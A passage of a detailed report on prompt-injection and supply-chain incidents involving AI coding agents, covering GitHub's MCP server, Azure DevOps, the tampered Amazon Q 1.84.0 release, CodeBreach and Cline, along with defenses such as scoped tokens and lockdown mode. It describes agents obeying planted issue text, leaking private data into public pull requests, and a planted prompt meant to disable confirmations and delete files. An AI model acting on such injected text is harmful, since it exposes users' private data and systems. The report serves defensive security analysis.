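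GitLab had updated its own site by the time it announced each patch, but customers who run GitLab on their own servers remained at risk until they installed the patch themselves. GitLab publishes the details of each flaw, including the researcher's instructions for reproducing the flaw, 30 days after releasing the patch. GCVE's page on the private-issue leak reproduces a May 2025 entry from a Russian vulnerability database. The entry lists working attack code as publicly available and information about real incidents as still being clarified.

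Press and database accounts were less careful to distinguish possible thefts from actual ones. According to the OECD monitor's AI-generated summary, the researchers leaked confidential details of zero-days, security holes the maker has not yet repaired. Legit had described this only as a further use of its method, with a hypothetical GitLab employee as the victim. In November 2025, eSecurity Planet's *Multiple GitLab Vulnerabilities Allow Prompt Injection and Data Theft* called rogerace's attack the most serious flaw in that month's patch. GitLab had scored it 3.5, below the 7.7 it gave a cross-site scripting flaw fixed in the same patch.

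## The GitHub MCP server and private repositories, 2025

GitLab built Duo into its own site, whereas GitHub publishes a free program, the GitHub MCP server, that connects a user's account to an outside assistant of the user's choice. Like Duo, the assistant works with the user's permissions, in every repository (a project's files and their history) that the user's access token covers. On 26 May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs published a demonstration in which an assistant connected this way read a planted bug report and copied its user's private details onto a public page.

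The researchers attacked demo repositories under their own account, so there was no real victim. When they write that their scanner helped them discover the problem "in the wild", they mean that it found the weakness in a widely used product.

### What the agent did

The demo account had a public repository with a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a public repository, and the researchers opened one while playing the attacker. The issue praised the game, complained that its author was too little known, and asked for a section about the author in the README, the page that introduces a repository, using whatever the author's other repositories contained. It added that the author did not care about privacy. It also asked for a list of all the author's other projects, which Willison considers the key to the attack because the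 server could also read the private repositories.

All of this text was visible in the issue, so the user could have read it, but people give their issues to an agent largely to avoid reading them.

The user was running Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's Claude Desktop app. Invariant Labs reports that the user asked Claude to look at the issues in the Pacman repository "and address them", so a pull request was a natural result. Claude went through the issues, found the planted one, read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the Pacman project. The pull request revealed the user's salary, a plan to move to South America, and the names of private projects, including one called Jupiter Star.

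Invariant Labs describes one successful attack and gives no success rate. The demonstration shows that a plainly worded request could steer a model that was then very new, but not how often this would happen. Invariant Labs also reports that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors miss this attack, but it does not name them.

### The session, one confirmation at a time

The table below is a reconstruction from the written accounts, with gaps filled in based on how GitHub normally works. The researchers also published a trace of the whole session. The real session may have included more calls or had them in a different order. The table is based on the assumption that the user had to confirm every call.

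| Step | The agent's action | What the confirmation would show | How it would look to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the open issues in Pacman | A request to read Pacman's issues | Exactly the job the user gave |
| 2 | Opens the planted issue | The number of one issue | Part of the same job |
| 3 | Looks up the user's other repositories | A search under the user's own name | A little odd, but harmless |
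| 4 | Reads the README of each repository, public and private | A file called README and the name of a repository, once for each | Background reading, though in other projects |
| 5 | Creates a branch (a separate line of work) in Pacman | The name of the new branch | The usual start of any fix |
| 6 | Saves a longer README to that branch | The file's name and, in the details, its full new text | An improvement to the documentation |
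| 7 | Opens a pull request | A title, a description and the name of the branch | The result the user expected |

A careful user had two good chances to stop the leak. At step 4, the name Jupiter Star would have appeared in a task about Pacman, which is suspicious but can have an innocent explanation, since programmers often reuse code across projects. At step 6, a user who opened the details and read them would have seen the salary inside a long file. Step 7 may get the most attention because it looks like the moment of publication, but its confirmation might not have contained any private details, since the agent had already saved them in the README.

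Reading one's own private file is harmless, and people who run public projects often edit their README files. The harm came from copying text from the private file into the public README. No single confirmation would have revealed this, because the request to save the README does not show where the new text came from. To notice it, the user would have had to remember at step 6 what the agent had read at step 4.

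### Confirmation in practice

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so every step in the table had a review point. According to Invariant Labs, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching individual actions. The company gives no figures for this and does not specify in its post which setting the demonstration used. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* presents the point more cautiously, as something the researchers suspect.

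The number of confirmations gives people a reason to switch them off. In the reconstruction above, a one-sentence request on an account with five private repositories would produce twelve. On most days all twelve would be legitimate, and the user would learn to always approve them. The MCP specification calls for a person to approve tool use, as DevClass notes, but this becomes a burden in heavy use, and it protects users only if they check all the details of each action.

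Standing approval also tends to cover more than the user intended. Someone who allows an assistant to read files while working on Pacman may have allowed it to read files everywhere, because the approval applies to the tool, which works on every repository. The developer akhilesharora observes in *Exfil through an approved tool* that a list of permitted tool names would let the whole attack through, since the user had a legitimate reason to allow each tool. akhilesharora makes Herkos, a program that controls and records agents' tool calls, and concedes that it would have produced a reliable record of the leak but not prevented it.

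As a compromise, a user could give standing approval for read operations and confirm each write. In the reconstruction, that would cut twelve confirmations to three, but one of the three would contain the private text, and the user would still have to read it to catch the leak.

### A pull request is public from the start

Programmers treat a pull request as a draft, which it is for the project's code. The demo user could have rejected the agent's proposal, leaving the Pacman README unchanged. But heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out that everyone could see the private information in the pull request, even though it did not end up in the README.

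Merge review is meant to keep bad changes out of a project, but it cannot prevent a leak in a public repository, because GitHub shows a pull request to everyone as soon as someone creates it. Marking the pull request as a draft prevents merging but does not hide the text. Branches in a public repository are also public, so in the reconstruction the details were already exposed at step 6.

Ruth's draft reply stayed on her own screen until she sent it, which gave her time to check it. The Pacman user did not have that time. Even if they had noticed the salary and closed the pull request a minute later, the text would have remained readable on the closed page, and an attacker subscribed to the repository would already have received a notification. An agent that prepared its changes on the user's computer and left the user to upload them would give the user time to check, but it would add a step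 to each change.

### Whether GitHub could repair it

Invariant Labs announced a "critical vulnerability" in GitHub's server but argued that the server's code had no flaw. The server had carried out valid requests from a program with a valid token. The attack also didn't involve "tool poisoning", in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. In the company's view, the weakness arises when an agent that reads strangers' text can also reach private data, so it affects every assistant that uses the server, whichever model it runs on, and GitHub alone could not remove it by changing the server.

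That is mostly right. The server receives requests without the user's prompt, so it cannot tell whether reading Jupiter Star serves the user or a stranger. But GitHub could reduce the danger by withholding strangers' text from the agent, and it later added an option to do so.

According to akhilesharora, some practitioners thought the token was at fault. If the user had issued a token for the Pacman repository only, GitHub would have refused the requests at step 4, whatever the model tried and however little attention the user paid. Invariant Labs also advises giving agents access only to the repositories they need, but objects that token permissions are often too rigid for agents' work. The objection has some force for people who switch between projects all day and would have to keep changing tokens, but much less for someone who wants help with the issues of one public game.

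### One repository per session

To avoid that rigidity, Invariant Labs proposes a rule that a monitoring program enforces while the agent works. The program compares each call with earlier ones and stops the session with an error if two calls name different repositories or owners. In the reconstruction, the agent has already read Pacman's issues when it asks for Jupiter Star's README, so the program blocks the request. The rule does not require anyone to recognise the planted text or read the confirmations.

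Step 3 may have a gap. An account-wide search does not name any one repository, so unless the rule also covers searches, the agent could still learn and publish the names of the private projects. Those names were part of what leaked.

The rule preserves "full functionality within authorized boundaries", as the company claims, only for work that stays inside one repository. Many companies keep a program and the code library it depends on in separate repositories, and a repair often changes both. A user could not ask an agent to make that repair in one session, or to summarise the week's issues across several projects. They would have to open a session for each repository and transfer the information by hand. The rule also blocks harmless combinations, such as reading one public project while working on another. It does not protect private material inside a single project, such as the confidential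 issue titles that Duo could publish in its reviews.

Another kind of rule would label the data. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes such a rule for GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product that runs AI agents in GitHub's build service. Each piece of data from a private repository carries a tag. An agent can read the data only if it already holds the same tag, and it can write only to places that carry every tag it holds. Under this rule, no agent could have both read Jupiter Star and written to Pacman's public README. Unlike the one-repository rule, this one would let an agent work across several public projects in one session. But an agent with access to anything private could not publish, even text unrelated to the private material.

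GitHub has not yet fully enforced the scheme. When the group published its description, the product tracked private data but did not stop it from leaving, and the group acknowledged that its existing filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". A workflow's owner can restrict an agent to chosen repositories, but by default the agent can access every repository that the token can reach.

Invariant Labs sells products in this area. Its Guardrails enforces the one-repository rule, its MCP-scan looks for dangerous combinations of tools, and its post ends by inviting readers to become customers. The company therefore has an interest in presenting the problem as one that GitHub cannot fix and that ordinary tokens handle badly. DevClass notes that tools of this kind are not a complete fix either. The demonstration is still sound, and Willison, who took no part in the research, also wrote that he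 did not know what the best fix was. He had worried that people would create the dangerous combination he saw in Duo by connecting several MCP servers, but GitHub's server provided the whole combination by itself.

### What GitHub changed

akhilesharora found no public response from GitHub to the demonstration. The flaw has no CVE number, and a report by a community member who reproduced the attack in August 2025 expired without an official answer. GitHub did change the server that year, however, and gave prompt injection as a reason, without mentioning the Pacman case.

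On 13 August, GitHub (2025) announced that its hosted version of the server would check agents' calls to public repositories for passwords, keys and similar secrets. The server blocks any call that contains one unless the user chooses to go ahead. GitHub accurately describes the danger as public issues that trick agents into revealing credentials, and warns that the check will not stop leaks of other data. The Pacman pull request would have passed the check, because salaries and the names of private projects are not credentials.

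In December GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter would have affected several of the GitLab cases, but not the Pacman issue, whose text was in plain view. Neither of these default protections would therefore have stopped the original demonstration.

The same announcement introduced Lockdown mode, which could have stopped the attack. When a user turns this mode on, the server withholds text in public repositories written by anyone without push access (permission to change the project's code). The agent would have received an error instead of the planted issue. Someone had proposed a similar filter by the time of the disclosure, and DevClass called the idea "interesting but crude" because it would also remove many useful contributions.

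That criticism still applies. The demo user wanted help with issues on a public project, and such issues come largely from people without push access. GitHub itself recommends turning Lockdown mode off for agents that sort incoming issues, plan work from them or look for spam. The mode therefore suits only agents that don't need to read strangers' bug reports.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August 2026 attempt to read two issues in a repository the tester did not belong to. The server refused both requests, even though the tester believed that one of the issue authors had push access. The error messages suggest that the server refused them because it could not look up the authors' permissions. This is safer than allowing access when the lookup fails, but it makes lockdown mode unsuitable for reading other people's projects.

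*CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in GitLab's vulnerability database, describes a bug in Lockdown mode that affects installations where several people share one server over the web. The server kept the credentials of the first person to sign in and used them for every later user's Lockdown checks.

### Azure DevOps, July 2026

Fourteen months after the Pacman demonstration, the security company Manifold Security published a similar attack on Microsoft's official MCP server for Azure DevOps, a service where companies store code, run builds and keep project documents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes how a contributor to one project opens a normal-looking pull request with a hidden HTML comment in its description, and the server passes the comment to the agent.

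In Manifold's test, a reviewer asked an agent to check the pull request. The agent started a build process in a different project, read a confidential wiki page that the contributor could not open, and posted the page as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read it. The reviewer's permissions covered every call. Manifold attributed the problem to "the sequence and intent, driven by text that a human never saw". The result was the same with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

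Manifold had switched off confirmation for individual tools. With confirmation on, the reviewer could have noticed that a review of one project was starting a build in another, which is more conspicuous than a request to read a README. Like the Pacman case, the attack shows what standing approval permits, but not how many reviewers work that way.

Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which surrounds outside text with markers so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The server applied it to wiki pages and build logs, but not in the function that returns a pull request's description. The Hacker News found on 21 July that the function still lacked it. Adding it would help, but neither spotlighting nor role tags stop prompt injection on their own.

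A Microsoft spokesperson called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk" and did not say whether the company would change the code. Microsoft noted that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person must then use an AI tool on the planted text. It advised customers to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them, but a reviewer who did so carefully on the website could still miss the comment. As of 21 July there was no fixed release or CVE number, and The Hacker News knew of no use of the method outside Manifold's tests.

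The Azure attack repeated the design of the GitHub attack. In both, one session combined an outsider's text, a user with wider access than the outsider, and a place to write that the outsider could read. The leaked wiki page, like the Pacman pull request, was visible as soon as the agent posted it. The Azure attack is harder to carry out because a complete stranger could not open the pull request. It also involved an ordinary omission that Microsoft can correct, whereas the Pacman researchers found no such mistake in GitHub's code.

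Earlier in July 2026, researchers at Noma Security showed that a public issue could also lead an agent in GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows to post the contents of a private repository in a public comment, according to MCP Directory's *GitLost*. Critics again replied that the researchers had given the agent too broad a token, and a narrower one would indeed have prevented the leak. In the Azure DevOps case, a token limited to the project under review would likewise have stopped the agent at its first step, the build in another project.

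## Amazon Q Developer extension, July 2025

In July 2025, an outsider stole an access token that had more permissions than it needed and used it to add malicious code to the Amazon Q Developer extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The added code was meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources. AWS released it in version 1.84.0, but an error in the code kept it from working.

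The Slack, Copilot, GitLab and GitHub cases were researchers' demonstrations. The Amazon Q case was an attack in the wild, in which someone altered the product without permission and users received the altered version. The same thing happened with the coding tool Cline in February 2026.

### The pull request that Amazon did not merge

Press reports often describe a malicious pull request that Amazon approved. For example, Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) says a hacker submitted a normal-looking request and Amazon accepted it without noticing the harmful commands. Corey Quinn, who comments on Amazon's cloud business at Last Week in AWS, said, "A hacker submitted a PR. It got merged." The security company Koi, in *Amazon's AI assistant almost nuked a million developers' production environments*, asked how the request had passed review and whether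 someone had taken over a reviewer's account.

The attacker gave a different account, claiming to have submitted a pull request and planted the code afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the first press report. Michael Bargury, who demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, quotes the attacker on his blog, mbgsec (2025), as saying they had sent the pull request at the end of June from "a random account with no existing access", received "admin credentials on a silver platter", and inserted the code on 13 July. In this version, the pull request gave the attacker credentials, and the attacker added the harmful code separately.

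According to AWS, a pull request could expose credentials through CodeBuild, the AWS service that builds the extension. CodeBuild needs a GitHub access token to fetch a project's code. Building a pull request runs code written by the person who submitted it, and the token was in the memory of the environment where that code ran. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had reported to AWS that a pull request could use an automatic build to copy the token. While investigating, AWS (2025) found that an attacker had already done this and taken the tokens for two of its public repositories, one containing the VS Code extension and the other a programming library for Microsoft's .NET.

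An "inappropriately scoped" token let the attacker write to the repository, according to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). The attacker committed the code directly, and AWS's release process automatically included it in the next version.

AWS's account is more convincing than the common one, in which Amazon merged a bad pull request. It fits the order of events that the attacker described, and AWS had little reason to invent an over-permissioned token, which is embarrassing for a company that sells cloud security. Closer review might have stopped a bad merge, but it would not have protected the token, because the build had already run.

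### From the first commit to the clean version

Bargury reconstructed the attack from GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. Zenity Labs, part of the security company he co-founded, republished his work as *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. The table combines his timestamps with the date of AWS's first bulletin, all in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 19:26 | A user adds a file described as a stable backup. Bargury finds nothing harmful in it. |
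| 13 July, 19:41 | AWS's automation account creates a tag, a label that marks a particular state of the code. |
| 13 July, 20:10 | The user lkmanka58 adds the destructive prompt to the backup file. |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script on the main branch, so that it fetches the altered file. |
| 17 July, 20:29 | AWS releases version 1.84.0. |
| 18 July, 23:21 | AWS reverts the change to the packaging script. |
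| 19 July, 03:58 | AWS releases version 1.85.0, without the planted code. |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its report. |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin. |

Version 1.84.0 was therefore the current version for about 31.5 hours, which Quinn rounds up to "roughly two days". Koi's "five whole days" is close to the five days and three hours that the altered packaging script stayed in the repository, but no user had received anything for almost the first four of those days. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* dates the clean version to 24 July, which would make the exposure about a week, but the release record shows that AWS published it five days earlier.

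Some machines were exposed for longer than 31.5 hours because editors that did not update kept the planted code. AWS eventually told customers to remove version 1.84.0 wherever they had it, including in modified copies. AWS also withdrew the version from distribution but did not say when.

### What version 1.84.0 contained

The attacker's change had two parts, an altered backup file and lines added to the packaging script. The added lines did nothing during tests, but when AWS built a version for the public, the script replaced one of the extension's source files with the altered backup. Koi says the backup came from a repository the attacker controlled, but the code Koi prints points to Amazon's own repository, as does Bargury's analysis. A check for downloads from unfamiliar websites would not have flagged it.

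The altered file would start Amazon's AI assistant on the user's computer when the extension launched. It would switch off the assistant's confirmations and prompt it to delete local files, then the cloud resources that the user's Amazon credentials could reach.

This was prompt injection only in a loose sense, though many reports use the term. The extension itself would have presented the attacker's text as the user's request, so better separation of instructions and data would not have helped. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack, a technology news site, that AI "wasn't the problem. It was the bait." iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* notes that the ability to add code to the release would also have allowed the attacker to run deletion commands directly or install software that steals information.

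SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) puts the extension's installations at over 964,000. That figure counts all installations since launch, so it does not show how many people received version 1.84.0, a number nobody has published. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025), an AI-generated database entry, nevertheless describes "nearly a million users" as exposed.

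### Whether the planted code ran

AWS found that the planted code reached users but "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, disagrees in *CodeBreach*, saying that the attacker's code failed because of a typo but "did execute on end users' machines". The Stack also reports that the faulty prompt could be seen executing on customers' computers.

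Amazon's own description of the flaw, in NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), largely settles the disagreement. The planted code runs when the extension starts, but the syntax error stops it from successfully calling the assistant. Each company is therefore partly right, since the attacker's code ran on users' computers but the assistant never acted on the destructive prompt. AWS's wording is more reassuring because it leaves out that an outsider's code ran.

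No one has documented any deleted files. Quinn objected early on that AWS could not know this, since the prompt told the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where AWS could not look. That was a fair criticism of AWS's first statements, which gave no reason for its confidence. The syntax error provides a reason, because AWS can show without inspecting customers' computers that the command could not start. Wiz and the attacker also agree that the code was defective.

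The attacker told 404 Media that the defect was deliberate, and that they wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit its poor security. The claim that it was deliberate has some support. Bargury told The Stack that the attacker had chosen a Sunday, studied the build scripts and kept the harmful prompt off the main branch, and someone that careful could easily have tested the command first. But the defect could still have been a mistake, and without it the code would have been dangerous to users whatever the attacker intended. The OECD entry credits "safeguards" with preventing damage, but AWS does not name any safeguard that stopped the code.

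### How AWS changed its account

In its first bulletin, AWS (2025) reported that someone had "attempted" a potentially unapproved code modification and that the issue "did not affect any production services or end-users". It also listed version 1.84 as affected. Customers who read only the first part had little reason to think the altered code was on their computers.

AWS then revised the bulletin at least twice. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes an intermediate version, in which AWS said it had found the commit through "deeper forensic analysis" and believed that poor formatting would have stopped it from working. AWSInsider dates the bulletin to 19 July, four days too early, and reports that the attacker put the prompt in pull requests to both repositories, which AWS does not claim. In the version of 25 July, AWS acknowledged distributing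 the malicious code, described the token and assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-8217.

An AWS spokesperson had told reporters that customers could install version 1.85 "as an added precaution", but by 25 July AWS was advising customers to remove every copy of 1.84.0 from use. Amazon scored the flaw 5.1 out of 10, a medium rating.

AWS released the clean version almost five days before it published any warning. The Information argued in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that an earlier advisory would have let customers check their computers at once. A former AWS manager told the site that the silence was arguably worse than the malicious code. AWS may have wanted time to protect other CodeBuild customers, since the same technique could have exposed their tokens, but its spokespeople had not explained the delay on the record.

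Quinn believes AWS acted only because a reporter asked questions. AWS credits security researchers, and it removed the code more than four days before 404 Media published its report. The reporter may have contacted AWS before the removal, but Quinn gives no evidence of that.

### Why no review stopped the release

The attack passed through the build, the main branch, packaging and release, and AWS could have stopped it at each of them.

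AWS CodeBuild ran the attacker's pull request without requiring anyone at AWS to read it first. CodeBuild can limit automatic builds to trusted contributors, and AWS recommended this to its customers after the attack. The extension's project either had no such filter or had one that did not work. Building and testing a pull request before reading it is dangerous if a stranger's code runs next to a token with permission to change the project.

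With the token, the attacker could skip the merge review and commit directly. GitHub's branch protection setting can require other people's approval before a change reaches the main branch. Moore lists it among the controls that might have prevented the attack, along with signed commits, which carry cryptographic proof of who made them. In its CodeBuild bulletin, AWS acknowledges that the technique works "absent sufficient repository controls and credential scoping". Branch protection might still have failed if the attacker really had administrator rights, as they claimed, because an administrator can change a project's rules. A read-only token would have prevented the direct commit regardless of the branch settings.

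Packaging was harder to review because the harmful text was not on the main branch, where a reader would have seen only an instruction to fetch a file during production builds. That instruction was suspicious in itself and was publicly visible for almost four days before the release. But the attacker had copied the description and author date from another developer's genuine change, so anyone skimming the project's history saw a routine fix. The script did nothing in test builds, so a successful test was no evidence that the public version would be safe.

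At release, AWS could have compared the finished package with the main branch and found one source file that did not match. It could also have reviewed the changes since version 1.83.0, as Bargury later did to confirm that version 1.84.0 included the altered script. AWS does not mention either check in its bulletins. Users received the extension from the correct publisher under a normal version number, so they had no reason to refuse it.

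AWS was much more careful in removing the code. The pull request that reverted the packaging script had three reviewers, which Bargury found unusual after looking at the pull requests before and after it. AWS released the clean version about four and a half hours later. The project also changed its guidelines for outside contributions on 18 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*. AWS therefore had a working review process for the extension, but the attacker's commit did not go through it.

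### What remains unexplained

Nobody outside AWS has identified the pull request that leaked the token. Bargury searched GH Archive for activity by lkmanka58 in the extension's repository in June 2025 and found none. He later reported on mbgsec that he had found no deleted pull requests from that month either. The attacker may have used another account, gone through the .NET repository, or given 404 Media the wrong date. SC Media dates the pull request to 13 July, which would explain the empty June records but contradicts the attacker's account as Bargury quotes it. The Stack also notes that an attacker can replace the revealing version of a pull request as soon as the build has run, so the surviving record might look harmless.

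Koi regretted that AWS had deleted the pull request that introduced the malicious code, because it wanted to see the reviewers' discussion. If AWS's account is right, there was no such discussion. Other evidence did disappear, though, because lkmanka58's GitHub account and projects were gone by the time Bargury wrote his follow-up. He had looked at one of the projects the day before, and it contained attempts from June to gain access to an Amazon cloud account.

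Some of the events of 13 July remain unexplained. Bargury could not tell whether the user who added the harmless backup file was a bystander or whether the attacker had taken over that account. He also did not know who made AWS's automation account create the tag. A stolen token might explain it, but AWS has not confirmed this. The tag was created half an hour before the harmful version of the file, so someone presumably moved the tag later.

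Bargury, through The Stack, asked AWS when the attacker had obtained the tokens, what permissions they had, and how long its repositories had been vulnerable. He also wanted to know what AWS had asked GitHub to delete. He suspected that the problem went beyond the two repositories AWS had named.

### CodeBreach

A month later, Wiz found a similar weakness in four other AWS repositories and named it CodeBreach. Its researchers had started looking because of the Amazon Q attack.

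All four projects restricted automatic builds to approved GitHub users, one of the measures AWS had recommended in July. Each filter listed the account numbers of trusted people, but because it was missing two characters, it accepted any number that contained an approved one. GitHub numbers accounts in sequence, so the short numbers of old accounts appear inside the longer numbers of new ones. Wiz calculated that a new number containing a given six-digit account number became available about every five days, and it registered one.

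The researchers then submitted a pull request to AWS's software development kit for JavaScript, which many programs use to work with Amazon's cloud. The pull request fixed a real bug but also brought in a component that copied the project's GitHub token from the build environment. AWS had added protection against such copying after the Amazon Q attack but had overlooked one process. The token belonged to an automation account with administrator rights, and the researchers used it to make their own account an administrator, which let them change the main branch or approve any pull request.

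Wiz stopped there and reported the problem on 25 August 2025. It considers the potential damage far greater than in the Amazon Q case, because it found the library in 66% of cloud environments, and the website where AWS customers manage their accounts also uses it. Wiz sells cloud security products and has an interest in dramatic findings, but AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) confirms the central one, that an outsider could have gained administrative permissions over the four repositories.

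AWS repaired the filters and revoked the token within 48 hours, and both companies published their accounts on 15 January 2026. AWS checked its build logs and found that nobody else had used the flaw. This is stronger evidence than Slack's statement about its AI assistant, because such an attack would have left traces in AWS's records. AWS attributes the flaw to the settings of individual projects, not to CodeBuild itself. That is accurate for the filters, but AWS also strengthened CodeBuild's protection of tokens in memory. Wiz warns that a more capable attacker could still get around that protection.

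Customers can now require approval before CodeBuild runs an outsider's pull request. This would have given AWS a chance to stop both attacks. However, the approver still has to recognise a dangerous pull request, and Wiz's was designed to look useful. Wiz challenges its readers to find the change that triggered the build.

### Commands without consent

Version 1.84.0 was meant to switch off Amazon Q's confirmations, but the genuine product also ran some commands without them. Rehberger found that an attacker could plant instructions in a file and have Amazon Q run commands on a developer's computer without asking, because AWS had exempted several common commands for finding files and displaying text. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, he compares the effect to a GitHub Copilot flaw that Microsoft had given a CVE number, and notes that AWS did not issue one for Amazon Q.

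AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) confirms that the commands could run without human confirmation and that invisible characters could disguise them. AWS stresses that the developer had to have an open chat session and intentionally access the malicious file. That is a weak safeguard, because developers routinely ask assistants to read files they have not checked. AWS closed this gap on 17 July 2025, the same day it released the compromised version of the extension. That fix would not have stopped the planted code, which was designed to start the assistant with confirmations off.

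Rehberger also found that Amazon Q could leak data through commands that look up internet addresses. Like the images in GitLab Duo's answers, these lookups can carry private information to whoever runs the server. He reports on Embrace The Red that the leak could include API keys, while AWS refers only to "metadata". Since 29 July 2025, Amazon Q has asked for confirmation before running these commands. AWS made similar changes to Kiro, its AI code editor, on 1 August, but only for users who choose its supervised mode.

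In April 2026, Wiz found that Amazon Q could run commands from a project before the developer had asked it for anything. Projects can include a file that lists MCP servers, and starting such a server means running a command. According to Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, once a developer had opened the project and activated the assistant, Amazon Q ran the commands in this file without asking permission. In a test, the planted command used the developer's active Amazon login and sent details of the account to an outside server. Wiz mentions fake job interviews as one way to get a developer to open such a project.

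AWS and Wiz disagree about how much the developer had to approve. AWS states in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the user first had to trust the project when prompted. Wiz reports that there was no prompt and that nothing stopped the commands from running in untrusted folders. AWS may mean VS Code's general trust prompt for newly opened folders, but that would not explain Wiz's claim about untrusted folders. Even if AWS is right, a developer who trusts a folder in order to read its code has not knowingly agreed to run every command in its settings, so this is another case of one approval covering more than the user intended.

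AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April and released a fix on 12 May, as SecurityWeek's *Amazon Q Flaw Enabled Cloud Credential Theft via Malicious Repositories* also reports. Amazon Q now warns users about untrusted MCP servers before loading them from a project's files, and Wiz advises users to inspect the command before allowing it. The component containing the fix updates automatically for most customers, so they received the fix without approving anything, as many had received version 1.84.0.

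## The unauthorised Cline release, February 2026

In February 2026, someone used a stolen access token to publish an altered version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. As with the Amazon Q release, users received it from the genuine publisher's account. This time the token had probably leaked through another AI agent, which Cline's developers had set up to read bug reports from the public unsupervised. A researcher had warned the developers about that agent 47 days before the release.

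Programmers can use Cline as a code editor extension or as a command-line program. The altered version affected only the command-line program, which Cline distributes through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The two main accounts are *Post-mortem*, which Rizwan (2026) wrote for Cline, and *Clinejection*, by Adnan Khan (2026), the researcher who gave the warning.

### An agent that answered bug reports

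On 21 December 2025, Cline added an agent to its GitHub project to triage issues by reading and sorting each new report and giving a first response. Khan describes the aim as reducing the maintainers' workload. The build service started the agent whenever someone opened an issue. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes an example from Google that also gave a model strangers' reports to sort, collecting issues on a schedule and putting them into the model's prompt.

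Cline's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Its instructions included the title of the new issue, and it could edit files, search the web and run commands on its temporary host computer. Cline had also set it to let people without write access to the project trigger it. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore send text to a model that could run commands.

Rizwan reports that the agent could read the project on GitHub and write in issues but could not change the code. The only secret it could reach directly was the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. A maintainer who checked only these permissions would have seen little risk.

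The danger came from the build service's cache, which stores files for reuse to save time. All automated jobs on a project's main branch share one cache. Another job, which held the publishing tokens, used cached components to build and publish a test version of Cline every night. An intruder who controlled the triage job could replace those components with altered ones, which the nightly job would later run with access to the tokens. According to Khan, a change that GitHub made in November 2025 to how it clears the cache had made it much faster to replace cached components.

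The nightly tokens could also publish official releases. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline published its test and official versions under the same identity. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both versions.

### Why the model obeyed

The attacker could leave the injected text in plain view in an issue's title, because nobody had to read the title before the agent did. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the project, using his own API key. He wrote a title that presented a command as routine preparation for the job. Claude ran the command in every attempt, though Khan does not report how many he made.

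Opus 4.5 had resisted attackers better than any other model in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The outcome at Cline may have differed partly because Cline's software wrote the title straight into the agent's instructions, with no tag identifying it as a stranger's text. Contestants also usually had to conceal the attack in the agent's final answer, whereas at Cline no user was waiting for an answer.

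The command was for the agent to install an npm package. These packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the harmful code before it ran.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel for security reports and emailed Cline's security address the same day. On 8 January he emailed one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had tried to help by asking the team on Discord. He sent the chief executive a direct message on 18 January. On 7 February he wrote to the company again and received only a ticket number. He published his account on 9 February.

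Within 30 minutes, Cline removed the triage agent and began replacing its credentials, so the repair was easy. The delay happened because nobody acted on the report. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable", but Rizwan does not explain what happened to the messages.

Publishing a working method while the flaw was still open was risky, but the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same kind of mistake, and Khan had released a cache-tampering tool during earlier research. He had also noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that looked like someone using that tool. If he was right, keeping quiet no longer protected Cline's users.

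On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline tokens for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. He passed this on to Cline. The company replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials, that the old tokens no longer worked and that users did not need to do anything.

While replacing an exposed npm token on 9 February, Cline deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. Cline also compared its published releases with its source code and found nothing unauthorised. This check could reveal past misuse, but not whether someone could still use the token.

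### What version 2.3.0 did

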